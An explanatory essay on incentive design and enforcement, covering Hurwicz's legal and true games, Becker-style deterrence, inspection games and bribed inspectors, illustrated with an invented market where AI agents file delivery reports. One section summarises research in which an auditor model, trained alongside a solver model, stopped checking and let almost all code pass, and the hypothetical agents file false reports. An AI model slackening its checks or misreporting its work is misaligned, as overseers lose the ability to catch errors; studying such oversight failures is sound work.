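# Enforcement Power and Rule Capture in Incentive Design

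## What incentive schemes assume about the enforcer

An incentive scheme is a set of rules that rewards some actions and penalises others, so that people who pursue their own interests do what the rule-maker wants. Rental deposits, fines for late tax returns, sales bonuses and auctions of radio licences are examples. Economists study these schemes in a field called mechanism design. Leonid Hurwicz started the field in 1960 and shared the 2007 economics Nobel Prize for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson.

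Most research in the field focuses on what the rules should be and assumes that an enforcer, such as a state agency, court, platform operator or auditor, will detect breaches and impose penalties. Even a scheme with well-chosen rules can fail if the enforcer misses a breach, lacks the means to collect the fine or takes a bribe. A participant who is rich or strong enough may also get the rules changed instead of obeying them. Hurwicz devoted his Nobel lecture to the problem of enforcement.

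### Mechanisms and incentive compatibility

A mechanism is a set of permitted moves and a rule that assigns an outcome to each combination of them. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) describes Hurwicz's original version, in which the moves are messages. Participants send them to one another or to a centre, and a rule fixed in advance turns each collection of messages into an outcome, such as who gets which goods. The mechanism does not include the participants' preferences. Adding them makes it a game, and the usual prediction of how participants will play is a Nash equilibrium: a set of strategies, one for each participant, such that nobody gains by changing only their own.

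In a second-price auction, every bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to one bidder. If the best rival bid is $60, a bid of $100 wins her the painting for $60, as does any other bid above $60, while a bid below $60 would lose her a gain of $40. If the best rival bid is $130, she could win only by paying $130 for something worth $100 to her. Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so she can do no better than bid $100, whatever the others bid. Theorists call such a strategy dominant, and Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) states the general theorem.

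A mechanism is incentive compatible when following the rules is each participant's best choice if the others follow them too. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, divides this into honesty, which matters when a plan depends on information only the participants have, and obedience, which matters when it depends on actions that others find hard to monitor. The second-price auction meets a stricter condition, because honest bidding is best even against rivals who bid foolishly.

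### Why economists grant the designer commitment

All of this concerns the participants. About the designer, economists usually assume something much simpler, namely that she does what she announced.

The reason is largely mathematical. Myerson imagines a trustworthy central mediator to whom everyone reports in confidence. For any equilibrium of any institution, even one in which people lie, the mediator could collect honest reports, work out the lies each person would have told, run the institution on those lies, and recommend the resulting actions. Nobody would gain by lying to her, since she already lies on each person's behalf as well as that person could. Because of this result, called the revelation principle, a researcher looking for the best scheme need only consider those in which people tell the truth and follow the mediator's recommendations.

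A small trading problem from the same lecture shows how much then depends on the mediator's word. A seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to him and either $20 or $100 to the only buyer. All four combinations are equally likely, and each side knows only its own value. The mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's exceeds the seller's, has them trade at the price halfway between. This rule is not incentive compatible. A seller whose true value is $0 makes $30 on average if he admits it (he sells at $10 half the time and at $50 the other half). If he claims $80, he makes $45 on average, because he then sells at $90 half the time.

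Myerson's repair makes lying riskier. When one trader reports an eager value and the other a reluctant one, the mediator permits the trade only five times in six, at a price the reluctant trader is just willing to accept. Honesty and lying now both earn the seller $33.33, so he has no reason to lie. But one time in six the mediator has to forbid a trade that would leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. If she always lets them trade, honesty earns the seller $35 and lying earns him $40, so he does better to lie. She must also keep the buyer's report from the seller until he has made his own. Myerson notes that a seller who learned beforehand that the buyer had reported $100 would do better to lie, for an expected $66.67 against $50.

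The mediator here needs commitment, the ability to carry out a threat or promise even when she would later prefer not to. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, remark that economists often assume commitment for technical convenience, because the simple form of the revelation principle depends on it. Without commitment, the designer can use a participant's truthful answers against him later. A shopper who reveals in one purchase how much she would pay has reason to fear a higher price in the next, so she has reason to hide it. Doval and Skreta recover a version of the principle for a designer who keeps her word within each period but not from one period to the next. Their version adds the constraint that whatever the designer does later must be in her own interest at that time.

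The designer's temptation is easier to see in the auction. Suppose the winner bids $100 for the painting and the runner-up bids $60. The rules set the price at $60, but if the bids are secret, the auctioneer can claim that somebody else bid $99 and charge the winner that. Akbarpour and Li (2020), who use the same $100 bid and $99 charge in *Credible Auctions*, point out that the winner can't detect this, because a real second bid of $99 would look the same to her. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer his full mail bid on every lot, even when the runner-up had bid considerably less. A bidder who expects this should bid below $100, so the theorem about honest bidding, which assumes that the auctioneer follows the announced rules, doesn't apply to her auction.

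Akbarpour and Li call a mechanism credible when the auctioneer prefers following the rules to every deviation that no single bidder could detect. An auction in which the winner pays her own bid is credible because the auctioneer can't raise the price by inventing other bids. The ordinary ascending auction is also credible with a suitably chosen minimum price, because an auctioneer who calls out fake bids above that minimum risks driving real bidders away. But a real auctioneer could behave worse than their model allows. They note that it excludes one who hires pickpockets to raise revenue, or who sells counterfeit copies of the object to several bidders at once. New work still normally assumes commitment. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) assumes that the designer can commit and can offer rewards, which in one application are free and unlimited.

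### The legal game and the true game

In an invented example, AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps, trade for their owners in an online market. When a seller's agent reports a delivery, the market's operator releases the buyer's payment. A false report gains the seller $10,000. The operator detects 5% of false reports and can collect at most a $100,000 deposit from an owner.

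The rules of this market allow a seller's agent to deliver and say so, or fail to deliver and admit it. The agent can also break the rules by delivering nothing and reporting a delivery. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, built his account of enforcement on this difference. He called the moves that the rules allow legal strategies and the other feasible moves illegal strategies. The legal game is the one designers write in the rules and hope people will stay within. The true game, which people play, contains every feasible move, legal or illegal, and the consequences that actually follow.

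Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, uses chess to illustrate how a legal game relates to the true game that contains it. Either player can reach across the board at any time and grab the other's king. The rules of chess don't make this physically impossible, but players refrain because it would damage their reputations outside the game. Formally, each player's set of legal strategies is a subset of a larger set of feasible ones, and the true game has the same payoffs as the legal game when everybody plays legally.

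Hurwicz used both games to define successful enforcement. His strong definition requires that every illegal strategy be dominated by some legal one, meaning that the legal strategy leaves the player better off whatever the others do. A "weak" version requires only that a player be no worse off by staying within the law. He doubted whether it was reasonable to require so much, because a normally law-abiding person may lose by keeping the rules when everyone else is breaking them. For example, a tax office with enough staff to audit ten returns thoroughly can deter one would-be cheat among a thousand honest taxpayers, but it can do very little about a thousand cheats.

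Hurwicz suggested that a weaker concept would be more sensible but did not define one. Myerson defines a legal game as enforceable if, for each player, whenever all the others play legally, every illegal strategy gives a strictly lower payoff than some legal one. The tax office meets this definition but not Hurwicz's. Myerson accepts that many different sets of rules can then be enforceable in the same society, which some theorists would find untidy. Which set prevails depends on what people expect one another to treat as the rules.

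Trockel and Haake (2017), in *Thoughts on Social Design*, object that the weaker definition is too permissive because it offers no protection when players coordinate on an illegal equilibrium they prefer. They think people trust a mechanism only if they expect it to punish everyone who breaks the rules. The objection seems right as an ideal but too demanding as a description of institutions that work, since few tax offices could survive universal evasion. Even if a scheme passes Myerson's test, a person judging it still needs to determine how easily the participants could start breaking the rules together.

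The two games also explain why Hurwicz denied that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself. Some economists had argued that it needs no enforcement because, by definition, no player gains by departing from it alone. Hurwicz replied that this argument contains two hidden assumptions. The first is that players consider only legal strategies. The bidder in the second-price auction cannot improve on a bid of $100 by bidding differently, but she might do better by bribing the auctioneer or threatening her rivals, and the equilibrium calculation leaves out those moves. The second assumption is that machinery exists to produce the promised outcome. Someone has to hand over the painting and collect the money. Hurwicz's own example was Social Security, where the legislation describes who should receive what, and agencies must check each claim and raise the funds. If that work is impossible or costs too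 much, he wrote, "even the most attractive mechanism remains a utopia".

### Who guards the guardians

Including the enforcer in the true game creates a new problem, because the enforcer has illegal strategies too. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. If every inspector needs another inspector, the chain never ends, and, as Hurwicz wrote, "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Yet he saw that people enforced many rules tolerably well, and he offered several ways the chain can end.

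The chain can end in a physical device. Hurwicz mentions spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit, and tribes in what is now Washington State that punished offenders by leaving them on an island without a boat. He thought this was perhaps the least important of his answers. A device works only if someone installs it honestly, it can react to the kind of breach that occurs, and nobody with access switches it off. In the invented market, software could hold the deposits and release the payments without a human inspector, but if it acts on delivery reports, a false report triggers payment just as a true one does.

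The chain of guardians can end in a person who cares about the rules. Hurwicz coined the word "intervenors" for people whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who also have the power, money, charisma or standing to discourage it in the guardians below them. He believed that they are rare but exist, and that well-functioning societies try to pick their judges and rulers from among them. This answer assumes that such people are available, that the selection process can tell them from people who merely talk like them, and that the office comes with enough power.

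Voters can also be the final check on enforcers. If the police are corrupt and their elected supervisors tolerate it, citizens can vote the supervisors out. That threat gives the supervisors a selfish reason to keep the police honest. The police in turn guard the citizens, so the chain of enforcement forms a loop. For this to work, the vote must be free, the public must find out about the corruption, and enough people must care about it to act (Hurwicz speaks of an aroused public).

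He also describes a case without voters, in which members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials set up a sting and had the corrupt members arrested, which advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame. Self-interest was enough to break the chain of bribes, but only because someone outside it had the authority to do so and something to gain.

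The last answer is a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2, so three guards are enough for everyone to be watched. Hurwicz adds the condition that being watched must make a guard honest, and meeting that condition is most of the difficulty. The arrangement fails if the three guards agree to split the treasure. Myerson points out that a guard who judges whether a colleague has done his job must also judge how well that colleague watched the next guard, so each guard's task grows until they have to judge collectively. He concludes that a circle at the top of a state needs something like a court, a group small enough to hear the evidence against any member together, whose members broadly trust one another's judgment. The risk that this trust will collapse, and that every member will then start to abuse his own power, deters wrongful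 verdicts.

None of these answers holds everywhere. Hurwicz cites Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as a law that nobody enforced effectively. He thought whether a society can carry out a mechanism depends on what its members want.

### Six conditions to test

Hurwicz used what he called "casual empiricism" to establish that enforcement can succeed without an endless chain of guards. His examples don't show how to tell in advance whether a particular scheme will hold. That requires looking for moves in the true game that would defeat it. In the invented market, the operator's rules are secure only if all of the following are true, and a serious failure of just one can make cheating worthwhile.

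1. The enforcer sees breaches. The operator catches one false report in twenty, and a seller whose agent files the other nineteen keeps the money.
2. The enforcer collects penalties. The operator can write any fine it likes into its rules, but it can take no more than the $100,000 deposit. Whether that is enough depends on the deterrence condition, the requirement that the chance of punishment times the penalty be at least the gain from the breach.
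3. Inspectors stay loyal. An employee who discovers a false report knows something that the seller would pay to keep quiet.
4. The enforcer carries out its threats and keeps its promises. Expelling a trader who brings in a large share of the market's fees hurts the operator as well as the trader. And an operator that may keep forfeited deposits has a motive to find breaches that never happened.
5. Participants cannot change the rules. Sellers who persuade the operator to count a dispatched parcel as a delivered one no longer need to lie.
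6. Participants cannot leave. An owner who can withdraw the deposit and move to another market before the operator finishes its investigation has little to fear from the result.

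## Calculating whether the penalty deters

Whether a penalty deters depends on both its size and the chance of being caught. A $50 parking fine on a street that a warden checks every hour can deter more drivers than a much larger fine on a street that no warden visits. The usual way of combining the two factors comes from the economist Gary Becker, who assumed in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. He thought this assumption could replace special theories about what is psychologically wrong with criminals.

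Suppose a breach gains someone g, the enforcer punishes a fraction p of breaches, and the penalty is f. A person who cares only about average gains and losses, whom economists call risk neutral, expects to lose p × f by cheating. The rule deters him if

p × f ≥ g.

In the invented market, a false report gains the seller $10,000 but carries a 5% chance of a $100,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $5,000, so a false report earns the seller $5,000 on average.

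The same calculation works for real penalties. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives two examples. China fines unlicensed exporters between five and ten times their illicit turnover, and Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the unpaid amount plus a fee of up to $100. If an exporter counts the whole turnover as gain, a fine of ten times turnover deters him when the authorities catch one such export in ten, and a fine of five times turnover deters him when they catch one in five. For a $5 toll and the full $100 fee, Virginia needs to catch about one evader in 21.

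### Setting the fine by the harm

Economists usually ask how large the fine should be, which is a slightly different question. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, start with an enforcer who catches everyone, in which case the best fine equals the harm. Suppose a firm can dump waste in a river, which does $50,000 of harm, or pay to have it taken away. With a $50,000 fine, the firm pays for removal if that costs $30,000. If removal costs $80,000, it dumps the waste and pays the fine, and in their accounting society is $30,000 better off than if it had paid for removal.

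When the enforcer catches only some offenders, the fine has to make up for those who escape. If it catches one dumper in four, a fine of $200,000 keeps the average payment at $50,000. In general, the best fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection, or h/p.

This formula lets people break the rule whenever their gain exceeds the harm to others. That makes sense for some kinds of pollution, but Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubted that society puts any positive value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime. A rule-maker who wants to stop a breach altogether should compare the expected penalty with the gain, as the deterrence condition does. In the market, both methods give a penalty of $10,000 / 0.05, or $200,000, if the buyer loses the same $10,000 that the seller gains.

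### Becker's case for large fines, and its limits

Inspectors cost money, while a fine mostly moves money from one person to another. A 1% chance of losing $1 million deters a risk-neutral person just as well as a 10% chance of losing $100,000, but requires only a tenth as much detection. Becker therefore concluded that, if offenders are risk neutral, society does best by lowering the probability of conviction almost to zero and raising the fine to match. He suggested that this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so severely while catching few offenders.

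Becker also had doubts, because juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, and studies of seven American felonies had found that the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of the sentence did. In his model this means that offenders like risk, though the data would also fit offenders who pay little attention to a distant penalty. Either way, halving detection and doubling the fine would lead to more crime. The same change would reduce crime among people who dislike risk, but a rare, ruinous fine is a heavy burden on them, and Polinsky and Shavell show that the best fine for such people is generally below the maximum.

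A more basic problem is that nobody can pay more than they have. With detection at 1%, the market's operator would need to take $1 million from an owner who has deposited $100,000. Once the penalty is at its maximum, only a higher detection rate can increase deterrence, and the lowest rate that deters is the gain divided by the maximum penalty. In the market, that is $10,000 / $100,000, or 10%. If the operator could collect only $20,000 from an owner, it would be 50%.

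Even an enforcer that weighs all the costs correctly may stop short of this rate. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the expected fine equals the harm, a slightly lower detection rate tempts only people who gain about as much as the harm they do. Society loses almost nothing from those extra breaches and saves on inspectors. A public agency that follows their advice will therefore knowingly leave some harmful acts undeterred, so someone who needs full compliance shouldn't assume an efficient enforcer will deliver it.

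*The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) considers a richer and a poorer group who face the same chance of being caught. The enforcer should take everything the poorer offenders have, which still deters them too little, and fine the richer ones more. It should add prison only after the fine has reached its maximum, because prison costs society money and, in their model, a fine does not. The market's closest equivalent to prison is expulsion. If an owner expects $100,000 of future profit from trading there, losing the right to trade as well as a $100,000 deposit would double the penalty, provided the owner can't come back under another name.

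It also matters whom the operator fines, because an employee or other agent may be unable to pay. In their survey, Polinsky and Shavell recommend fining the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, at least for the part of the fine that the agent can't cover. The market does this by holding deposits from owners.

### Comparing two repairs

The operator can meet the deterrence condition by doubling either the detection rate or the deposit. The expected penalty rises to $10,000 if it detects 10% of false reports, or if it still detects 5% but raises the deposit to $200,000. Either change leaves the seller exactly indifferent, so a cautious operator would increase the rate or the deposit by more. Neither change is enough if the gain from a false report grows.

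The larger deposit saves the operator from hiring anyone, but it costs the owners money. With 1,000 owners, it would tie up another $100 million, which at 5% interest costs them $5 million a year. Owners who can't raise $200,000 have to leave, however honest they are. Extra detection costs the operator money instead, but some of that spending may also help detect other violations. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a police officer waiting for speeding drivers also sees people littering. Similarly, an inspector who checks whether a parcel arrived may notice that it contained the wrong goods.

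Neither repair is enough if a seller's agent can file several false reports before the operator catches one. Suppose the agent files ten at once, for a gain of $100,000. With 10% detection, the operator has a 65% chance of catching at least one, but it can take the $100,000 deposit only once, so the expected penalty is about $65,000. With 5% detection and a $200,000 deposit, the chance is 40% and the expected penalty is about $80,000. Cheating is profitable in both cases. To prevent this, the operator has to limit how much an owner can collect before the operator checks the deliveries, or require a deposit that grows with that amount.

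Another repair is to punish a step that makes the harm likely, which can require a smaller fine. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. A fine for the spill would have to be $10 million, which the company may be unable to pay. A fine for using the tank needs to be only $1 million, if inspectors always find such tanks. Similarly, the market's operator could require a courier's tracking number for every parcel. Since software can check every report for a number, a $10,000 fine for omitting it would remove the profit from a false report, unless the agent can forge the number.

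### Small breaches, false convictions and people with nothing to lose

Taking the whole deposit for any breach backfires because someone who is already going to commit a minor breach loses no more of it by committing a serious one. Stigler wrote that a thief who will lose his hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. Marginal deterrence is the extra deterrence that stops someone who is already going to break a rule from doing something worse. It requires the expected penalty to rise with the seriousness of the breach.

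In the market, a severe penalty for a small breach could cause larger ones. Suppose the operator takes the full $100,000 deposit from any agent that admits to a late delivery. An agent that falsely reports an on-time delivery loses the deposit only one time in twenty, so agents have a reason to lie.

Lower penalties for small breaches tempt some people who would otherwise have behaved. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that when the same people can choose either of two harmful acts, the penalty for the less harmful one should still be somewhat lower than the usual formula gives. Some people will then switch from the more harmful act, and the harm this prevents outweighs the harm from the additional small offences.

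Fines can't deter a person who has nothing left to lose. An owner who has already forfeited their deposit faces no further penalty, so even certain detection won't deter them. The operator has to immediately stop that owner from trading, or collect a new deposit before allowing another trade.

Mistakes also weaken deterrence, including wrongful convictions. Suppose the operator checks 10% of all deliveries and takes the $100,000 deposit from everyone it finds lying. If it makes no mistakes, a liar expects to lose $10,000 and an honest seller nothing. If it wrongly convicts one in ten of the honest sellers it checks, an honest seller expects to lose $1,000. Lying then costs only $9,000 more than honesty, which is less than the $10,000 a liar still gains. Polinsky and Shavell's general formula multiplies the expected penalty by one minus the sum of the wrongful acquittal and wrongful conviction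 rates, so both errors reduce deterrence equally. But wrongful convictions fall on people who obeyed, and those people usually far outnumber the offenders. This is a strong reason to avoid enormous fines when people dislike risk.

### Why a larger penalty can reduce inspection

All these calculations treat the detection rate as a number that the operator sets. In practice, inspectors decide how hard to look, and they have less reason to look when there is little to find. Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which one AI model, the solver, answers questions and another, the auditor, decides whether to send an answer for a closer check. In the paper, a model has incentives only in the sense that training makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

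The solver gains b from misbehaving, for example by giving a wrong but persuasive answer. If the auditor checks that answer, the solver loses D, the gap between the reward for a good answer and the reward for a bad one. The auditor gains c for catching a bad answer and loses k on every check. It loses a further w if the checked answer turns out to be good. In the simplest version, a check always reveals whether the answer is good.

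Suppose that b is smaller than D and k is smaller than c. If the solver always behaved, the auditor would save money by never checking. But if the auditor never checked, the solver would misbehave, and checking would be worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent.

The solver is indifferent when its benefit from misbehaving equals its expected loss. If the auditor checks a fraction q of answers, this means q × D = b, so

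q = b / D.

If a fraction m of answers are bad, a check earns the auditor m × c − (1 − m) × w − k on average. Setting this to zero gives

m = (k + w) / (c + w).

The penalty D appears only in the formula for checking. The rate of misconduct depends entirely on the auditor's payoffs.

In the market, suppose a seller gains $10,000 from a false report and an inspector decides which reports to check. Each check costs the inspector $100 of effort. The inspector earns a $900 bonus for catching a false report and loses $100 for bothering an honest seller. The table shows what happens if the operator doubles the penalty or raises only the bonus.

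| Penalty | Bonus for a catch | Reports checked | Reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $900 | 10% | 20% |
| $200,000 | $900 | 5% | 20% |
| $100,000 | $1,900 | 10% | 10% |

Doubling the penalty halves the amount of checking but leaves sellers as dishonest as before. Raising the bonus halves the number of false reports. So if inspectors can choose how much they check, the $200,000 deposit reduces inspection but does not make sellers more honest.

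The result holds only if the inspector can't commit to a checking rate. Das and colleagues study an auditor who announces audit probabilities in advance and keeps to them. They prove that higher penalties or cheaper audits can then only help, even if the people being audited settle on the equilibrium worst for the auditor. So before relying on a larger penalty, the market's operator should fix the amount of checking, for example by having software draw 10% of reports at random and requiring inspectors to check every report drawn.

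### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues point out that learning agents generally will not settle into the mixed equilibrium, so they tried changing the rewards during training. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small language model for programming, as both solver and auditor. Given a programming problem, the solver wrote Python code or declined to answer. If it wrote code, the auditor either wrote a single test meant to expose a bug or let the code pass. The researchers then checked the code against known tests.

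Training lasted 80 rounds. In each round a controller chose one of eight reward schedules, favouring those that had recently done well on separate problems, and then the solver and auditor trained under that schedule. The researchers scored correct programs highest, gave some credit for errors that the auditor caught and a little for declining, and penalised uncaught errors heavily.

They compared this with three baselines that used the same number of training steps. In the first, the solver trained alone. In the second, both models trained under a fixed reward for correctness. The third kept the default reward schedule throughout. The controller's eight schedules were based on this default.

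The researchers counted every wrong program the solver submitted as a hallucination. With changing rewards, the hallucination rate on the validation problems fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The baselines ended between 59.8% and 62.2%, so the final rate was 52% lower than that of the best baseline. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, the rate was 56.75% with changing rewards, which is 32% lower than the 84% with the fixed reward for correctness.

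Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. It chose its refusals fairly well. When the researchers forced it to attempt the LiveCodeBench problems it had declined, 99% of the answers failed, compared with 85% when they forced it to answer everything. But it solved fewer problems overall than the model trained on the fixed reward for correctness. The main comparison also used one training run for each method, and programming has unusually reliable tests of who was right.

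The default schedule failed in the way the inspection game predicts. As the solver became more competent, the auditor had less to gain from inspecting, and at one point in training it let 99.7% of the code pass untested. This is good evidence that a fixed reward can destroy oversight. It doesn't confirm that a larger penalty leaves misconduct unchanged, because the controller switched between whole schedules and the researchers didn't vary the penalty alone.

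As a safeguard, they also propose that a judge, such as a person, examine every answer the auditor flags and a random share of those it doesn't. Neither model would know in advance which answers would be examined, so an auditor that stayed silent could lose reward for errors it had missed. Random review sets a minimum chance of detection, but the penalty still has to be large enough for that chance to deter.

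### When too many people cheat at once

Even diligent inspectors can run out of time, as when a tax office can audit only ten returns but faces a thousand cheats. Kleiman (2009), in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, describes a school class in which the pupils learn that they can get away with almost anything. The same pupils with the same teacher could have settled into good behaviour instead. Both patterns sustain themselves, and an accident at the start of term may decide which one the class falls into.

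The market could have the same problem. Suppose 1,000 sellers can each file one false report a month, and the operator can tell which reports look suspicious but has only enough staff to prove 50 cases. If all 1,000 cheat, the operator punishes 5% of them, and with a $100,000 deposit the expected penalty is $5,000. If only 400 cheat, the same staff can punish 12.5%, and the expected penalty is $12,500, which is more than the $10,000 gain. The tipping point is 500 cheats. With fewer, each cheat does better to stop and the number falls towards zero, but with more, every honest seller does better to start and the number rises to 1,000.

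A detection rate of 5% may therefore be a result of widespread cheating as well as its cause. When everyone cheats, the operator needs to prove just over 100 cases a month to make cheating unprofitable. This extra effort can be temporary, because the original staff can keep cheating down once fewer than 500 sellers do it. The operator might not even need extra staff if it concentrates on some sellers at a time, an idea Polinsky and Shavell mention for tax audits. If it announces that it will investigate 400 named sellers first, each of them faces a risk of detection of at least 12.5%. Once they stop cheating, it can add more names while still giving priority to anyone in the original group who starts again.

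*Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) analyses a case with two potential offenders and an enforcer who can investigate only one. If both commit the same offence, each has an even chance of escaping. Someone who offends alone is more likely to be investigated. For a middle range of gains from offending, both may obey in one equilibrium and both may commit a serious offence in another, even though the maximum penalty is the same.

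They find that the case for marginal deterrence depends on whether there is a crime wave or most people are obeying. During a crime wave, some reduction in the penalty for moderate offences always helps, because it gives serious offenders a reason to do something less harmful. When most people are obeying, the same reduction may do more harm than good by making moderate offences attractive. An operator facing mass fraud might therefore offer a smaller penalty to sellers who admit that they failed to deliver, and be less generous when fraud is rare.

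### What tax audits in Denmark showed

It is hard to tell from ordinary crime statistics whether detection deters crime, because places with more crime often hire more police. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment on Danish income tax. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* gives the sample as 42,784 taxpayers. In the first year, tax officials thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

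The audits found substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, but almost none on income that employers, banks or other third parties had already reported to the government. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income, but had no effect on third-party-reported income. Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes pay their taxes mainly because most of their income is hard to hide, and much less because they are reluctant to cheat.

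This is strong evidence that people respond to the risk of detection, and it fits Becker's model well. The letters changed the expected chance of an audit but not the size of the fine, so the study can't show whether a larger fine would have worked as well.

It also suggests a better fix for the market than hiring twice as many inspectors. If couriers reported every delivery directly to the operator, software could compare their records with the sellers' reports and catch nearly every mismatch. The software would keep checking at the same rate when cheating is rare, and a sudden wave of false reports wouldn't overwhelm it. But this works only if couriers can't profit from lying for a seller.

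### Signs that a penalty is not deterring

The number of penalties is a poor guide to the detection rate, because an enforcer that punishes few people may have an honest market or idle inspectors. Auditing a random sample can distinguish the two, as the Danish audits did. Suppose the market handles 50,000 deliveries a month and the operator thoroughly checks 500 of them, chosen at random. If 10 were falsely reported, there are probably about 1,000 false reports a month. If the operator normally punishes 50 of those, its detection rate is about 5%, which it can use in the deterrence condition.

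Sometimes offenders so far outnumber convictions that a rough estimate is enough. *The policy construction of illegal markets* reports that American courts convict barely 1,000 people of money laundering a year, while criminals probably launder hundreds of billions of dollars. That is more than $100 million for each conviction. Probably tens of thousands of people launder large sums, so most of them face only a small risk of conviction in any one year, however severe the penalty.

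An operator should compare the penalties it announces with the money it collects. If it fines owners $200,000 but recovers $100,000 on average, it should use $100,000 in the calculation. It should also look at who is cheating. If most false reports come from owners with small deposits, or from owners who have already lost theirs, the maximum penalty is probably too low for them. Owners who pay and soon cheat again may be treating the penalty as a business expense.

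Changes over time help identify the cause. If the operator raises the penalty and false reports stay level while inspections fall, the inspectors have probably relaxed, as in the inspection game. If false reports rise and the operator catches a smaller share of them, it may be running out of staff. The operator can also copy the Danish letters by telling a random group of owners that it will check all their deliveries next month. If those owners then report many more failed deliveries than the others, the ordinary risk of detection wasn't deterring them.

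## Keeping inspectors and auditors honest

Bribing an inspector is a form of collusion, a private deal between the inspector and the inspected party at the expense of whoever relies on the inspection. It undermines the deterrence condition, which depends on what an offender actually loses, because a bribe costs less than the fine.

### How a bribe shrinks the penalty

Suppose the market's operator has raised detection to 10%, just enough for a $100,000 fine to deter false reports. An inspector then catches a false report and offers to ignore it in return for a bribe. The seller gains from paying any bribe below $100,000, and an inspector who runs no risk gains from accepting any bribe. If they agree on $50,000, halfway between, the operator never learns of the false report. The expected penalty for a false report falls from $10,000 to $5,000, so the operator has to double detection again,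 to 20%, to restore deterrence.

A larger fine makes a larger bribe worth offering. With a $200,000 fine, the same bargain gives the inspector $100,000. The larger fine is still of some use because cheats pay more than before, but some inspectors who would have refused $50,000 will accept $100,000. An operator that follows Becker's advice to combine large fines with little detection therefore needs unusually loyal inspectors.

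Bribery also does damage that this calculation leaves out. The operator never learns of the breach, so it can't refund the buyer or expel the seller, and its records undercount breaches in the market.

### Making the inspector's job worth keeping

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, analysed inspectors in much the same way as Becker had analysed criminals. An inspector accepts a bribe if it is worth more than he expects to lose by taking it. Suppose somebody discovers a fraction q of all bribes, and an inspector who is caught loses his job. Let L be the amount by which that job, counting all future pay, is worth more to him than his next best one. He refuses a bribe of b if q × L ≥ b. No seller will offer more than the fine f, so the operator rules out every bribe if

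q × L ≥ f, or L ≥ f / q.

If one bribe in four is discovered, deterring a $100,000 bribe requires that the inspector's job in the market be worth $400,000 ($100,000 / 0.25) more than the alternative. This is the deterrence condition again, with the inspector as the potential offender. The $400,000 figure assumes that he keeps the bribe even when he is caught. If the operator can take it back, $300,000 is enough.

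An operator that can't afford $400,000 still benefits from paying a smaller premium, because an inspector who risks losing a good job will demand a larger bribe. The table assumes that the seller and the inspector split the gain from their deal equally.

| Extra value of the job | Inspector's expected loss from taking a bribe | Bribe | Detection rate that deters sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $50,000 | 20% |
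| $160,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 | 14.3% |
| $320,000 | $80,000 | $90,000 | 11.1% |
| $400,000 | $100,000 | None | 10% |

*Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) found a similar effect in a model of a factory inspector, where a heavier penalty for corruption can raise the bribe. So the operator shouldn't assume that corruption is getting worse if it hears that bribes are getting larger.

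The simplest way to make the job more valuable is to pay more. At 5% interest, an extra $20,000 a year forever is worth $400,000. But inspectors retire, and one with a year left has only about $20,000 of extra pay to lose. Becker and Stigler proposed combining a bond, higher pay and a pension. A new inspector would deposit $400,000, receive the $20,000 annual interest on it as extra salary, and get the $400,000 back as a pension on retirement. If the operator dismissed him for taking a bribe, he would lose the pension, so he would have $400,000 at stake every day of his career. Because he supplied the money himself, the operator would pay no more overall than for an ordinary job.

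Few people who apply to be inspectors have $400,000 to post as a bond. Without one, the operator has to pay the premium itself, and whoever does the hiring may start selling the jobs because they are so attractive. A bond also gives the operator a reason to dismiss honest inspectors and keep their money, so someone else should hold the bond and decide whether the inspector has forfeited it.

The condition also covers only one bribe at a time. Suppose an inspector settles ten cases at once, and each bribe has a separate one-in-four chance of being detected. He is 94% likely to be caught, but he can collect up to $1 million and lose the job only once. To deter him, the job would have to be worth about $1.06 million more than the alternative, so it is cheaper to limit how many cases one inspector can close alone.

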